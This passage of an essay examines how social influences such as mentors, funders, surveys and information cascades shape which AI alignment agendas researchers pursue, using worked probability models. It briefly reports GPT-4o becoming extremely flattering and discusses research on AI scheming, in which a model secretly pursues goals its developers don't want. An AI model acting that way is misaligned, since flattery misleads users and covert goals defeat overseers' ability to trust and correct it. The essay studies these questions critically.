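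Nanda summed up the change as a move from a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". This doesn't necessarily reduce the field's expected value. If a complete success were worth 100 and a medium one 10, a 5 per cent chance of the first would be worth 5 and a 60 per cent chance of the second would be worth 6. He wasn't sure that he valued a career in the field much less than before, although he now recommended different projects.

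Robert Wiblin, who hosted the interview, wrote in a heading of his summary that mechanistic interpretability is "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". Nanda was talking about where the next person would help most. He expected the field to attract too many applicants because it is so fascinating and has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. He therefore thought someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area. But he didn't want people unusually well suited to interpretability to leave, and he said he would be much less effective elsewhere himself. He also warned listeners not to assume he was right. Nanda's own tutorials had helped make the field popular, which makes his advice harder to dismiss as rivalry.

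### Potts's answer to sceptics

Potts published his reply to sceptics in August 2025, shortly before a meeting on the field's next five years organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. He was answering the claim that networks are too complex for anyone to understand in a useful way. Hendrycks and Hiscott would object that an advanced model's files can fill terabytes, and that any explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. Their objection is strong against anyone who wants a guarantee from interpretability, but much weaker against using it to find particular faults.

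He also points out that people dismissed number theory and neural networks as irrelevant before the two fields succeeded. These examples are encouraging, but they leave out the dismissed fields that didn't succeed.

Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case on safety. He couldn't name a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. If Potts had to stake his livelihood on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 soon provided an example of roughly this kind, though with a far simpler tool than those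 the field had spent 2024 developing.

### Did results or leaders cause the retreat?

The order of events rules out the simplest story, in which everyone was enthusiastic until Nanda's team changed its mind.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | MATS plans to reduce interpretability's share of fellows' research |
| October 2024 | Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that alignment researchers may one day turn away from the agenda |
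| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy asks for alternatives to sparse autoencoders |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues publish the probe results and deprioritise basic research on sparse autoencoders |
| April 2025 | Amodei calls for more interpretability research |
| July 2025 | Nanda says the field has already "corrected a fair bit" |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind announces its turn to practical problems |

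MATS had started to cut back on mechanistic interpretability before the tests because the field was crowded, not because the method had failed. Open Philanthropy had also wanted a wider range of methods before Smith and colleagues published anything.

There is good evidence that results changed some minds. The DeepMind team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and had good reason to hope they would outperform other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues hoped so too. The researcher from the auditing game cited three findings as reasons for becoming less optimistic. By contrast, the 2023 critique made many of the same general arguments but did not directly compare methods, and the surge in sparse autoencoder research came after it.

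But Nanda also tried to use his influence. He told 80,000 Hours that he had written the March post "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention, and that people often misread it as a claim that sparse autoencoders were useless. Anyone who dropped the method because of that misreading was following an opinion Nanda didn't hold and had missed his evidence.

Nobody can separate the two causes by date, because Smith and colleagues published the results and their recommendation in the same post. Paper counts also lag, and researchers may have begun many of the year's papers on sparse coding before March. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability, and 50 to 100 on sparse coding. Either the retreat was partial or much of it had yet to show up in the numbers.

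A better test would use the disagreement between leaders in spring 2025. Researchers close to Anthropic and those close to DeepMind had access to the same results, but Amodei was calling for more interpretability while Nanda's team was calling for less work on sparse autoencoders, the field's main method. If the results mattered most, both groups should have cut back on new sparse autoencoder projects at about the same rate. If researchers were following leaders, those close to DeepMind should have stopped sooner. An interviewer could also ask researchers when they began their last such project and whether they had read the results in detail before deciding what to do next.

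Newcomers are still interested in the wider interpretability agenda. In the summer 2026 MATS round, the interpretability streams drew almost as many applicants as the control and oversight streams, even though there were fewer interpretability streams. Some applicants will have wanted to use probes and others to reverse-engineer a whole network, so the total doesn't measure how many still share Nanda's original ambition.

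## Researchers' stated reasons compared with the social influences on them

If asked why they wanted to work on interpretability, those applicants would probably talk about the problem, and few would mention free autoencoders or what their friends were doing. Researchers mostly give similar reasons in print. They say that a problem is important, that people can make progress on it, that too few others are working on it, that it suits them, or that someone they trust thinks well of it.

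Ngo says in the discussion under *What just happened?* that he started with very different research and gradually came to think there was something very important in agent foundations. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that he believes the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics could improve technical work on alignment.

Marks relies more on tractability. He argues that if using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe has any chance of working, even slight improvements in the next generation are worth a lot. He thinks safety research has already produced some such improvements.

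Neglectedness matters most to AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) describes the company as excited about "pursuing neglected approaches to alignment". Irving cited personal fit when explaining why he left industry to join UK AISI. He thought the arguments for doing safety research inside AI companies were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". This explains only his change of employer, since he kept working on debate after the move.

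Researchers seldom write that they chose an agenda because they trusted someone's judgement, perhaps because it sounds like admitting that they hadn't checked the argument. One donor did give this kind of reason for a grant, writing that respect for Oliver Habryka's thinking and personal judgement had largely motivated it.

These reasons overlap with social influence. Researchers judge whether an agenda is neglected by looking at what other people work on, and a topic may suit Ines mainly because a good mentor had room for her. People also leave some influences out of their stated reasons and notice them only later. Ngo found that he had once strongly downvoted one of the few early posts about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He now thinks he did so because he feared the field would alienate OpenAI.

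### What researchers think their colleagues think

AE Studio's 2024 survey covered about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom it recruited through a LessWrong post. Most were under 30, and about 60 per cent had been involved for less than two years. About 18 per cent of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The company promised $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) put the total at just over $3,720, enough for 93 people, so some of the 125 may not have been eligible. They report that stricter inclusion rules didn't change the main results.

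Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, first for themselves ("I think X") and then for the field ("I think the community believes X"). They also rated how promising various research directions were and predicted how others would rate them. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, less so about getting AI to solve alignment, and least about theory. They predicted this ranking very accurately.

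Yet they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Both views can be true, because evaluations can be the best of the existing agendas even if those agendas leave out plausible approaches. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. This is a guess about motives, from a company whose own approaches would mostly count as theory.

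The accurate predictions show that the survey's respondents knew the field's ranking, but they don't show how the field arrived at it. If the respondents had read the same papers, judged them independently and reached similar conclusions, each could have predicted the others' ratings by assuming that they had reasoned the same way. If most of them had instead picked up the ranking from mentors and forum posts, they could have predicted the ratings just as well by repeating what they had heard. Even someone with no opinion could have done well by noticing which topics had the most people and papers.

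Respondents predicted their colleagues' views less accurately on other questions. They wrongly predicted that colleagues would see alignment and capabilities research as incompatible. Most also thought their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years, but didn't expect it themselves. If respondents usually adopted whatever they took to be the majority view, most would have expected it too. This is some evidence of independent judgment, though holding an unusual opinion about dates is much easier than working on an unpopular agenda.

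AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. They gave the risks from AI and other threats to humanity's survival an average of 3.84 out of five, but predicted that others would give them 4.43. Their predictions matched the movement's funding better than its members' opinions. AE Studio suggests that members had mistaken the views of large funders for those of the community. Alignment researchers' ratings of research directions showed no such gap. These researchers may have judged the directions much as their funders did, or adopted the funders' view.

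AE Studio published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether newcomers' ratings are closer to the field's average than those of more experienced people. That pattern could result from copying, but also from everyone having taken the same introductory course. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could rate a set of agendas, half the researchers could then see their colleagues' ratings, and everyone could rate the agendas again a week later.

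Between December 2024 and March 2025, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 515 experts about 105 areas of technical research, and 53 responded. Respondents rated the importance of areas they knew and said whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Eliciting latent knowledge scored highly for importance but not for tractability on this budget. Two researchers who agreed on all the facts could therefore choose different areas if one cared most about importance and the other about tractability.

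O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask respondents to predict each other's answers, so nobody can use their data to repeat AE Studio's comparison. They warn that newcomers without a ranking may follow the most visible labs or the prevailing approaches. But their ranking depends on very few people, and just three of them gave the top area its perfect score for importance. They also recruited mainly by inviting people who had written the papers used as examples of each area, so many of the ratings may have come from people who had already chosen to work on the area they were rating.

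More recent polls were designed to find disagreement. *What is the alignment community thinking?* reports on a survey about controversial questions by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. According to *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, many people have very different impressions of where the community stands on such questions. This is compatible with AE Studio's result, because people can know which agendas are popular and still misjudge opinion on the most disputed issues.

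Researchers can also agree after reading the same material. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, respondents agreed most strongly that more effort should go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. The critic who objected to the recommended memos pointed out that several of them had made this case. Attendees may have agreed because the memos' arguments were good, or the organisers may have chosen the memos because attendees already agreed.

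### Does a social cause undermine a reason?

As a student at Oxford, the philosopher G. A. Cohen learned to accept a sharp distinction between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and sentences that are true because of how the world is. People of his generation who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone there, and this bothered him even though he knew the arguments for his side.

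Ines could have the same worry about evaluations. Philosophers call the reasoning behind it a debunking argument, and in her case it has four steps:

1. She thinks evaluations are the most useful agenda because her mentor works on them.
2. She got that mentor because he had a place for her, not because evaluations are the most useful agenda.
3. She would therefore think this whether or not it was true.
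4. So the fact that she thinks it is no evidence that it is true, and she should be less confident.

Evaluations may still be useful even if social influences led researchers to work on them. Inferring that a belief is false from how someone acquired it is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. For example, the periodic table is correct even if a student took up chemistry because she admired her teacher.

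Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two. Ines might well prefer interpretability now if she had joined an interpretability stream, but for the argument to work, it must also be true that she would still believe in evaluations after working on them even if they didn't work. If she would have noticed that her tests kept missing abilities that users later found, then evidence still affects what she thinks of evaluations, even though she came to them by chance.

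Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 per cent of fellows would praise their agenda if it was promising. If 80 per cent would praise it even if it wasn't, hearing one fellow's praise should raise an undecided outsider's confidence that the agenda is promising from 50 per cent to only 53. If just 30 per cent would praise an unpromising agenda, the outsider's confidence should rise to 75 per cent. The argument therefore weakens a belief more when the person would have been more likely to hold it even if it were false.

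Social influence also affects some parts of a theory of impact more than others. Ines can check whether an evaluation detects a capability that she knows a model has. She can't check whether governments will act on the results, or whether the tests will still work on much more capable systems. She probably depends more on her colleagues' assumptions on those points, so those are the beliefs she has most reason to doubt.

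Social influences on a researcher matter less when the researcher publishes an argument, because readers can assess it without trusting the writer. Christiano worked at OpenAI, but a reader who dislikes the company can still check his claim that debate uses the same techniques as RLHF. But when a senior researcher says only that a direction feels promising, listeners have to rely on the researcher's judgement, so what shaped that judgement matters a great deal.

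When equally careful and well-informed colleagues agree with a researcher, how much more confident she should become depends on how independently they formed their views. Suppose each of five colleagues is twice as likely to endorse a good agenda as a bad one. If all five endorse an agenda after judging it independently, her confidence that it is good should rise from 50 to 97 per cent. If four of them copied the first, it should rise to only 67 per cent.

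Colleagues' opinions are usually only partly independent. A researcher may have first heard from Nanda that sparse autoencoders were disappointing, but then run her own comparison and been ready to disagree. Her opinion adds some evidence to his, though less than if she had never heard it.

Social incentives can be a reason to doubt dissenters' views as well. A commenter told Ngo that his contrarian posts had brought him status and upvotes, and that he too might be following incentives. Critics of popular agendas have readers, friends and sometimes donors who reward their criticism. Social influence can therefore be a reason to doubt one side in particular only if that side's members would have found it easier than their opponents to keep believing something false.

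### Kulveit and Wentworth on incentives

Ines might hope to solve the problem by being honest with herself. Jan Kulveit and John Wentworth disagreed about how well this works in the discussion under *What just happened?*, after Kulveit described how little his group had gained by withholding ideas that would have advanced capabilities.

Kulveit thinks most people can't keep turning down money and status for years without strain. They rarely decide to do something harmful for the money, because their beliefs gradually change until the rewarding option seems harmless or even helpful. He calls this an "epistemic distortion field" and says it affects unspoken assumptions as well as the explanations people give. He thinks intelligence doesn't protect anyone, because clever people invent better justifications.

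Kulveit supposed that Wentworth resists the incentives by weighing the danger from AI against his other wishes. He believed that Wentworth and tens of other people Kulveit knew could do this fairly sensibly. But he thought that people more often suppress their other wishes through a kind of internal dictatorship, which he considered unhealthy and bad for conceptual research. He preferred changing the incentives to asking people to keep sacrificing themselves.

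Wentworth agreed that Kulveit's account describes most people, but said that when he notices mainstream status drawing him towards a choice, he thinks "IT'S A TRAP!" rather than weighing the danger against the pull. He believes that people who follow the pull of mainstream status mostly end up conforming and gain less power than they expect. He thinks others could in principle learn the same reaction, but in practice they seem to have to learn it the hard way.

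One participant objected that not everyone rationalises, since at least one person in the discussion had said he cared more about the danger than about money. The participant also thought it must be healthier to admit to wanting money than to invent a noble reason for taking it. Kulveit replied that everyone probably rationalises somewhat. A campaigner who had left a job to help lead PauseAI Germany, and now had little money, said this didn't feel like a sacrifice. The campaigner also admitted thinking, while writing the comment, that it might bring status and donations.

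Some evidence suggests that researchers can reject an argument that colleagues at the same employer accept. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling the WebGPT team that its argument about honesty was obviously a poor one, and studied something else instead. Working at OpenAI therefore didn't force everyone to accept the argument, though it may have made the argument more attractive to those who did.

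Someone else thought that Ngo attributed too much to motivated reasoning and that ordinary disagreement could explain more. If AI systems will eventually do 90 per cent of alignment research, work that also improves their capabilities is less harmful, and a researcher who believes this can join an AI company without deceiving herself. Ngo would reply that companies reward people for believing it, though both explanations could apply to the same person.

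Wentworth's alarm may help him avoid one error, but it isn't enough to identify the best agenda, because it would go off for any popular agenda, good or bad. If he relied on it alone, he would reject some good agendas because they were popular, and the debunking argument would apply to his unpopular beliefs too. He allows that the obvious answer is sometimes wrong and that a risky trade-off can make sense on reflection, so he presumably means the alarm as a reason to look again.

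Kulveit's claim is hard to test by introspection, since a person whose assumptions have shifted will feel that she has only learned something. Checks that other people can see are more useful. Marks asks himself whether he would be glad if Anthropic published his research and every developer had it. If so, he takes this as good evidence that he isn't mainly trying to give Anthropic an advantage. He publishes less than he used to, and admits this may be a sign that his work is poorly targeted. Ngo recommends that people publicly state the beliefs a decision depends on, and say so when those beliefs turn out to be wrong or the decision comes to depend on something else.

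### The six cases compared

The same kind of check is possible in all six cases. For each one, the last column of the table gives an observation that would suggest people were acting on their stated reason and not only on the influence.

| Influence | Reason stated | Information the influence carried | What would show that the reason did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors: MATS | The project is exciting and has only just got going | Mentors' knowledge of failed projects and common bugs | Fellows who nearly joined another stream later work on much the same mix of agendas as those who did join it |
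| Funders: Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Experts think the starred topic is promising | Advisers' opinions, with a bias towards areas the evaluators knew | Researchers stay with the topic when the money moves elsewhere |
| Jobs: RLHF at OpenAI | Amplification and debate need RLHF as a base | Practical experience of which methods work on real models | People keep working on the later steps even when products don't need them |
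| Founders: MIRI | Alignment may require a clearer understanding of agency | An early and correct warning, but little about which mathematics would help | Researchers continue after the founders lose hope |
| Forums: eliciting latent knowledge | Developers need truthful answers to questions that people can't check | Counterexamples to proposed solutions, and votes | Contest entrants are still working on the problem a year later without a prize |
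| Fashion: sparse autoencoders | Understanding a model's internals would help control it | Shared results and tools, and the method's popularity | Researchers close to Anthropic and to DeepMind respond to the same results at the same rate |

So far, only the MIRI and OpenAI cases help much in separating researchers' stated reasons from the social influences on them. Demski planned to continue with tiling agents after losing both his salary and the founders' support, so his belief in the agenda evidently didn't depend on either. Irving kept working on debate at three employers. Leike's move to language models is harder to interpret, because he changed employers while the models were improving rapidly.

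People can also leave an agenda for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. A researcher who stops working on eliciting latent knowledge when the prize money runs out may still think it is the most important problem in the field but need to pay her rent.

To test herself, Ines could write down before her extension begins which results would make her leave evaluations, such as her tests missing most of the dangerous abilities that other teams find. She could give the list to a friend who works on a different agenda and ask for it back in a year. If those results had come in and she was still working on evaluations, she would have to explain why to someone who doesn't share her mentor or her employer.

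## When social influence makes a field's collective judgement worse

Even if everyone in alignment research checked their reasons as carefully as Ines plans to, the field could settle on the wrong agenda, because each person can draw a sensible conclusion from what others are doing while the group makes poor use of what its members know. Economists and philosophers have worked out several ways this can happen, and some conditions under which following others does no harm.

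### How an information cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes the simplest case, in which people choose one after another and each sees what earlier people chose but not why. Suppose newcomers must choose between two agendas, one better than the other, with no initial reason to favour either. Each newcomer has one piece of private evidence, such as the result of a small experiment, which points to the better agenda 70 per cent of the time. They all reason perfectly and care only about being right.

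The first newcomer follows her own evidence. The second can work out what that evidence was. If his own agrees with it, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. After two choices, the probabilities are:

- both chose the better agenda: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595
- both chose the worse agenda: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195
- they chose differently: 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.21

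If the first two agree, the third newcomer should copy them whatever her own evidence shows. Say they both chose evaluations and her experiment favours debate. Her evidence exactly cancels the first person's. The second person's choice is still weak evidence for evaluations, because he had an 85 per cent chance of following the first if evaluations are better and a 65 per cent chance if they aren't. She should therefore put the chance that evaluations are better at 57 per cent and join. The fourth newcomer knows that she would have joined anyway, so he learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choosers regardless of their own evidence.

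If the first two disagree, the third newcomer is back where the first one started. The probability that the group ends up on the worse agenda is therefore

0.195 + 0.21 × 0.195 + 0.21² × 0.195 + … = 0.195 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247

The group is wrong about 25 per cent of the time, hardly better than one newcomer working alone, who is wrong 30 per cent of the time. A cascade also starts quickly. The probability that none has begun after ten choices is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

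Suppose instead that 21 newcomers write down their choices before seeing anyone else's, and the field goes with the majority. The field goes wrong only if at least 11 have misleading evidence, which has a probability of 2.6 per cent. That is about a tenth of the earlier error rate, with people and evidence of the same quality.

Cascades are easy to break, because the case for the popular agenda still depends on the two choices that started the cascade, even after a thousand people have followed. Those two choices justify about 75 per cent confidence in the agenda. If someone publishes a single result favouring the other agenda, and it is as reliable as a newcomer's private evidence, confidence falls to 57 per cent. The next newcomer whose own evidence also favours the other agenda will then choose it. The shift in opinion about sparse autoencoders in 2025 looks a little like this, although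 the researchers who led it had several disappointing results rather than one.

Experimenters have tested the theory by asking people to draw marbles from a bag and announce in turn which colour they think is more common. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews these studies and finds that groups do waste information, largely as the theory predicts. Some individuals depart from the theory by announcing their own draw when they should copy, which helps the people after them. But people also fail to realise that they should ignore announcements made late in a cascade, and in one study they sometimes followed the cascade even when their private signal was strong enough to break it.

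Alignment researchers can see one another's evidence as well as their choices, because they publish experiments and argue about them. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if people can see their predecessors' evidence, enough contrary results will eventually change what they do. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues accept that learning from others can combine information efficiently. Groups also reach the right answer in the end if people occasionally have private evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier choices. A researcher who has spent two years on an agenda might have such evidence.

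The theory fits best where people see decisions without the reasons for them. The 1992 paper gives the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a manuscript. He can't judge its quality perfectly, so he leans towards rejection, and a third referee who hears of both rejections leans further. The same could happen when a funder learns that another funder has already turned a researcher down. A student who counts job openings, or notices which forum posts have the most upvotes, also sees other people's choices without their evidence.

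### Dividing ten researchers between two agendas

A field can also go wrong when everyone correctly identifies the most promising agenda. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) pointed out that the best choice for a researcher who wants to be on the winning side may be bad for the community. His example was the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Geology was better off because a few people persisted, whether or not du Toit was being reasonable.

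Suppose ten researchers can work on two agendas. Agenda A is more promising, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before. With n researchers, Agenda A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ) and Agenda B, independently, with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). These numbers are invented, and Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods couldn't both succeed, but the calculation works the same way.

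With all ten on A, the chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.028), or 58 per cent. With seven on A and three on B, A succeeds with probability 0.551 and B with probability 0.263, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.551) × (1 − 0.263) ≈ 0.669

| On A | On B | At least one succeeds | Share of success per person on A | Share of success per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% | 5.8% | – |
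| 9 | 1 | 63.9% | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 66.3% | 7.1% | 11.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 66.9% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 66.2% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.5% | 10.0% | 5.8% |

The tenth researcher on agenda A raises its chance of success by less than one percentage point, while the first on agenda B gives it a 15 per cent chance. Yet if all ten researchers want to work on the agenda most likely to succeed, they will all choose A. A very small field may be right to concentrate, because with only two researchers, putting both on A gives a 30.6 per cent overall chance of success, while splitting them gives 30.3 per cent.

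Kitcher thought ambition could improve how researchers divide themselves between agendas. Suppose each agenda that succeeds brings a prize, and everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning. The last two columns show each person's chance. When all ten are on A, each has a 5.8 per cent chance, and anyone who moves to B gets 15 per cent. A second and a third person also gain by moving. A fourth would cut her chance from 7.9 to 7.0 per cent, so she stays on A, and nobody on B gains by going back. In this example, ten people who care only about winning end up with seven on A and three on B, which is the best division for the field.

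Kitcher also showed how this can fail. Suppose B has no chance with fewer than three people. The first person to leave A would give up her 5.8 per cent chance for nothing, so nobody leaves. If the head of a laboratory can move three people together, each has an 8.8 per cent chance, so they gain by moving. He concluded that some local autocracy can make a community more flexible. A mentor with ten fellows or a funder who pays for a new team can likewise bring enough people to a neglected alignment agenda at once, so concentrated influence sometimes helps a field spread across more agendas.

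A bigger difficulty for alignment is that the prize has to go to those whose agenda works, and nobody can award it on that basis yet. Researchers instead get jobs and recognition by producing papers and tools and earning the good opinion of colleagues. If recognition depends on how many people can appreciate the work, an ambitious researcher in the group of three has a reason to join the group of seven, which would make the crowding worse.

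Kitcher argued that Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it doesn't solve the problem, even though it allows everyone to accept that A is more promising while some pursue B. Someone who wants to find the truth herself still has a reason to pursue whatever she thinks is most likely to be true. Working on B makes sense to her only when she sees herself as part of a group that also has people working on A.

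### Would researchers do better if they talked less?

Communication can also lead researchers to spread their effort across fewer options. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives the example of four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. The two above 50 per cent test the new treatment, while the others stay with the old one. The new treatment is better, but each test gives a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse.

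If all four share the results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. None of them now thinks the new treatment is worth trying, and because working on the old one produces no information about the new one, they never find out that they were wrong. This happens 16 per cent of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 56 per cent, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

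Zollman ran thousands of simulations of small groups of researchers choosing between two treatments. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only the results of two neighbours. The rings took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better treatment, because a run of unlucky results reached only a few researchers and someone usually kept testing that treatment. Researchers could abandon an alignment agenda in the same way if two early projects disappointed everyone at once, since nobody would be left to produce evidence for it.

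The size of this benefit depends heavily on the assumed success rates and the number of researchers. Zollman assumed that the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the simulations with a wider range of values. With ten researchers, each making 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

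They found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and options that are almost equally good. Agent foundations, with eight people on McAleese's list and few decisive results, seems closer to these conditions than interpretability. But the similarity is loose, since a medical researcher can at least count how many patients recover. Delay could also be very harmful in a field where many people expect human-level AI within a few years.

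In a preprint of the same title, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". They are more cautious in the published version, noting that they never saw the ring do worse in Zollman's kind of model, but they still recommend other remedies. Researchers could keep testing an option that looks less promising, or the field could require more data before anyone treats a question as settled. Either would have saved the new treatment in Zollman's example without withholding results. In Zollman (2010), a related study of conformity, the pressure to agree sometimes made groups more reliable, and when the pressure did harm, some ways of reducing it didn't help.

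### Two experiments on the wisdom of crowds

Experiments with people have also given mixed results. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 participants factual questions with numerical answers. Everyone answered each question five times. Between answers, some participants learned their group's average estimate, some saw all the individual estimates, and a control group saw nothing. Those who saw information about other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate. An outsider who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

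Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, came to a more hopeful conclusion. They recruited 1,360 people online and arranged them in groups of 40. In some groups everyone had the same number of contacts, and in others one person was connected to all the rest. Participants made an estimate, then revised it after seeing their contacts' average. Estimates converged in both kinds of group. The group's average became more accurate when everyone had equal influence. With one person at the centre, the result depended on that person's first guess, and the average often became less accurate if that guess was poor.

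Social influence can improve a group's average answer because people with better answers tend to change them less. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 100, 160 and 190, which gives an average of 150. If the first keeps her answer and the others move halfway to the average, the guesses become 100, 155 and 170, and the average falls to about 142. If all three move halfway, the average stays at 150. If the person who guessed 190 is at the centre of the group and the others move halfway towards his answer, the average rises to 170.

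In all the experiments, people who saw each other's answers became more alike in what they answered. The results conflict on whether the group also becomes more accurate when no one has special influence, and Becker's team had far more participants. Equal influence isn't the only thing that matters, however. Zollman describes another experiment in which groups with a mixture of local and distant contacts did better than groups in which everyone was in contact with everyone else, a result that the usual averaging model doesn't predict.

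Factual questions also make the hopeful result easier to get, because someone who knows the answer has a good reason to stick to it. In alignment, the person least willing to change her mind may have a better argument, or she may have spent five years on one agenda. It is not always bad for a few people to have many followers, since in the models Zollman reviews, groups do best when the most connected people are also the most reliable. That would favour listening closely to Nanda about whether an interpretability experiment works, but his number of followers is much weaker evidence that he can compare interpretability with agent foundations.

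### Lessons from ape-language research

In the 1970s several teams of psychologists tried to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and at first thought he was combining them into simple sentences. When Terrace reviewed video recordings of the lessons, he found that the teachers had often prompted Nim and that many of his signs copied theirs. The teachers knew Nim well and hoped he would succeed, so they had been ready to see meaning in what he did.

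In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, could go wrong in a similar way. They criticise the ape researchers for relying on anecdotes, attributing human traits too readily and lacking a clear theory, and they see signs of the same habits in work on scheming. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close-knit community that expects human-level AI soon. Because these people are worried about AI, they may be too quick to interpret an odd transcript as scheming.

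This is a warning about evidence, and its authors take the risk of scheming seriously. A striking transcript can attract newcomers to the evaluations or control agendas before anyone has checked how the researchers obtained it.

Researchers who study scheming can fairly reply that their experiments are easier to check. Few sceptics could have repeated the lessons with Nim, but anyone with access to a language model can run the same test a thousand times, change one sentence in the instructions and see whether the behaviour disappears. A close-knit field can also correct itself. Terrace had hoped that Nim would learn language, and Google DeepMind's team had hoped that sparse autoencoders would beat simpler methods, but both reported negative results. Bias can also favour the sceptics' view, since companies that sell models have a reason to see harmless confusion where others see scheming.

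The strength of this reply depends on whether people run the checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample was tiny, and only one person coded it. Even so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from zero to 28 per cent, so they are probably uncommon. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations seriously, which suggests that researchers don't ignore every doubt.

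### Conditions that favour distortion

As in the cascade, social influence does the most damage when people can see what others chose but not the evidence behind it. Alignment researchers often don't write up failed projects, companies keep some results private, and MIRI kept some of its research secret for years. So a newcomer might see that an agenda has fifty people and thirty papers without knowing how many people tried it and gave up.

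Large numbers can also hide how few sources people's opinions come from. Suppose 21 newcomers each adopt the view of one of three mentors, seven to a mentor, and that each mentor is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong whenever at least two of the mentors are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The error rate is 22 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent for 21 independent newcomers, and a survey of the 21 would look the same in both cases. Such overlaps may arise partly through hiring. Transformer reports that METR has hired former employees of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for his new team, Dovetail, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. His reason is practical, but the members of a team built this way will probably have read more of the same things.

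Rewards for agreement can hide evidence that people already have. Suppose Ines thinks an unpopular agenda has a 60 per cent chance of being better than a popular one. Working on the better agenda is worth 100 to her, working on the worse one is worth nothing, and the popular agenda comes with a secure job worth another 30. The expected value to her is 60 for the unpopular agenda and 40 + 30 = 70 for the popular one, so she takes the job. Newcomers then count her as one more person who thinks the popular agenda is better. In the marble experiments, people's behaviour also changed when the experimenters paid them for agreeing with others, or for the majority being right, instead of for their own accuracy.

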